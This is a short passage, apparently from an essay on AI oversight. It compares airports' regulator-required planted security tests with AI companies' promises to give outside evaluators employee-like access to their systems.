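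Airports are the best example of planted tests in routine use, probably because regulators require the tests, so an airport doesn't lose business to a competitor that skips them. AI companies are under similar competitive pressure. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require such access. Neither company's promise includes testing whether the staff understand what their agents have built.
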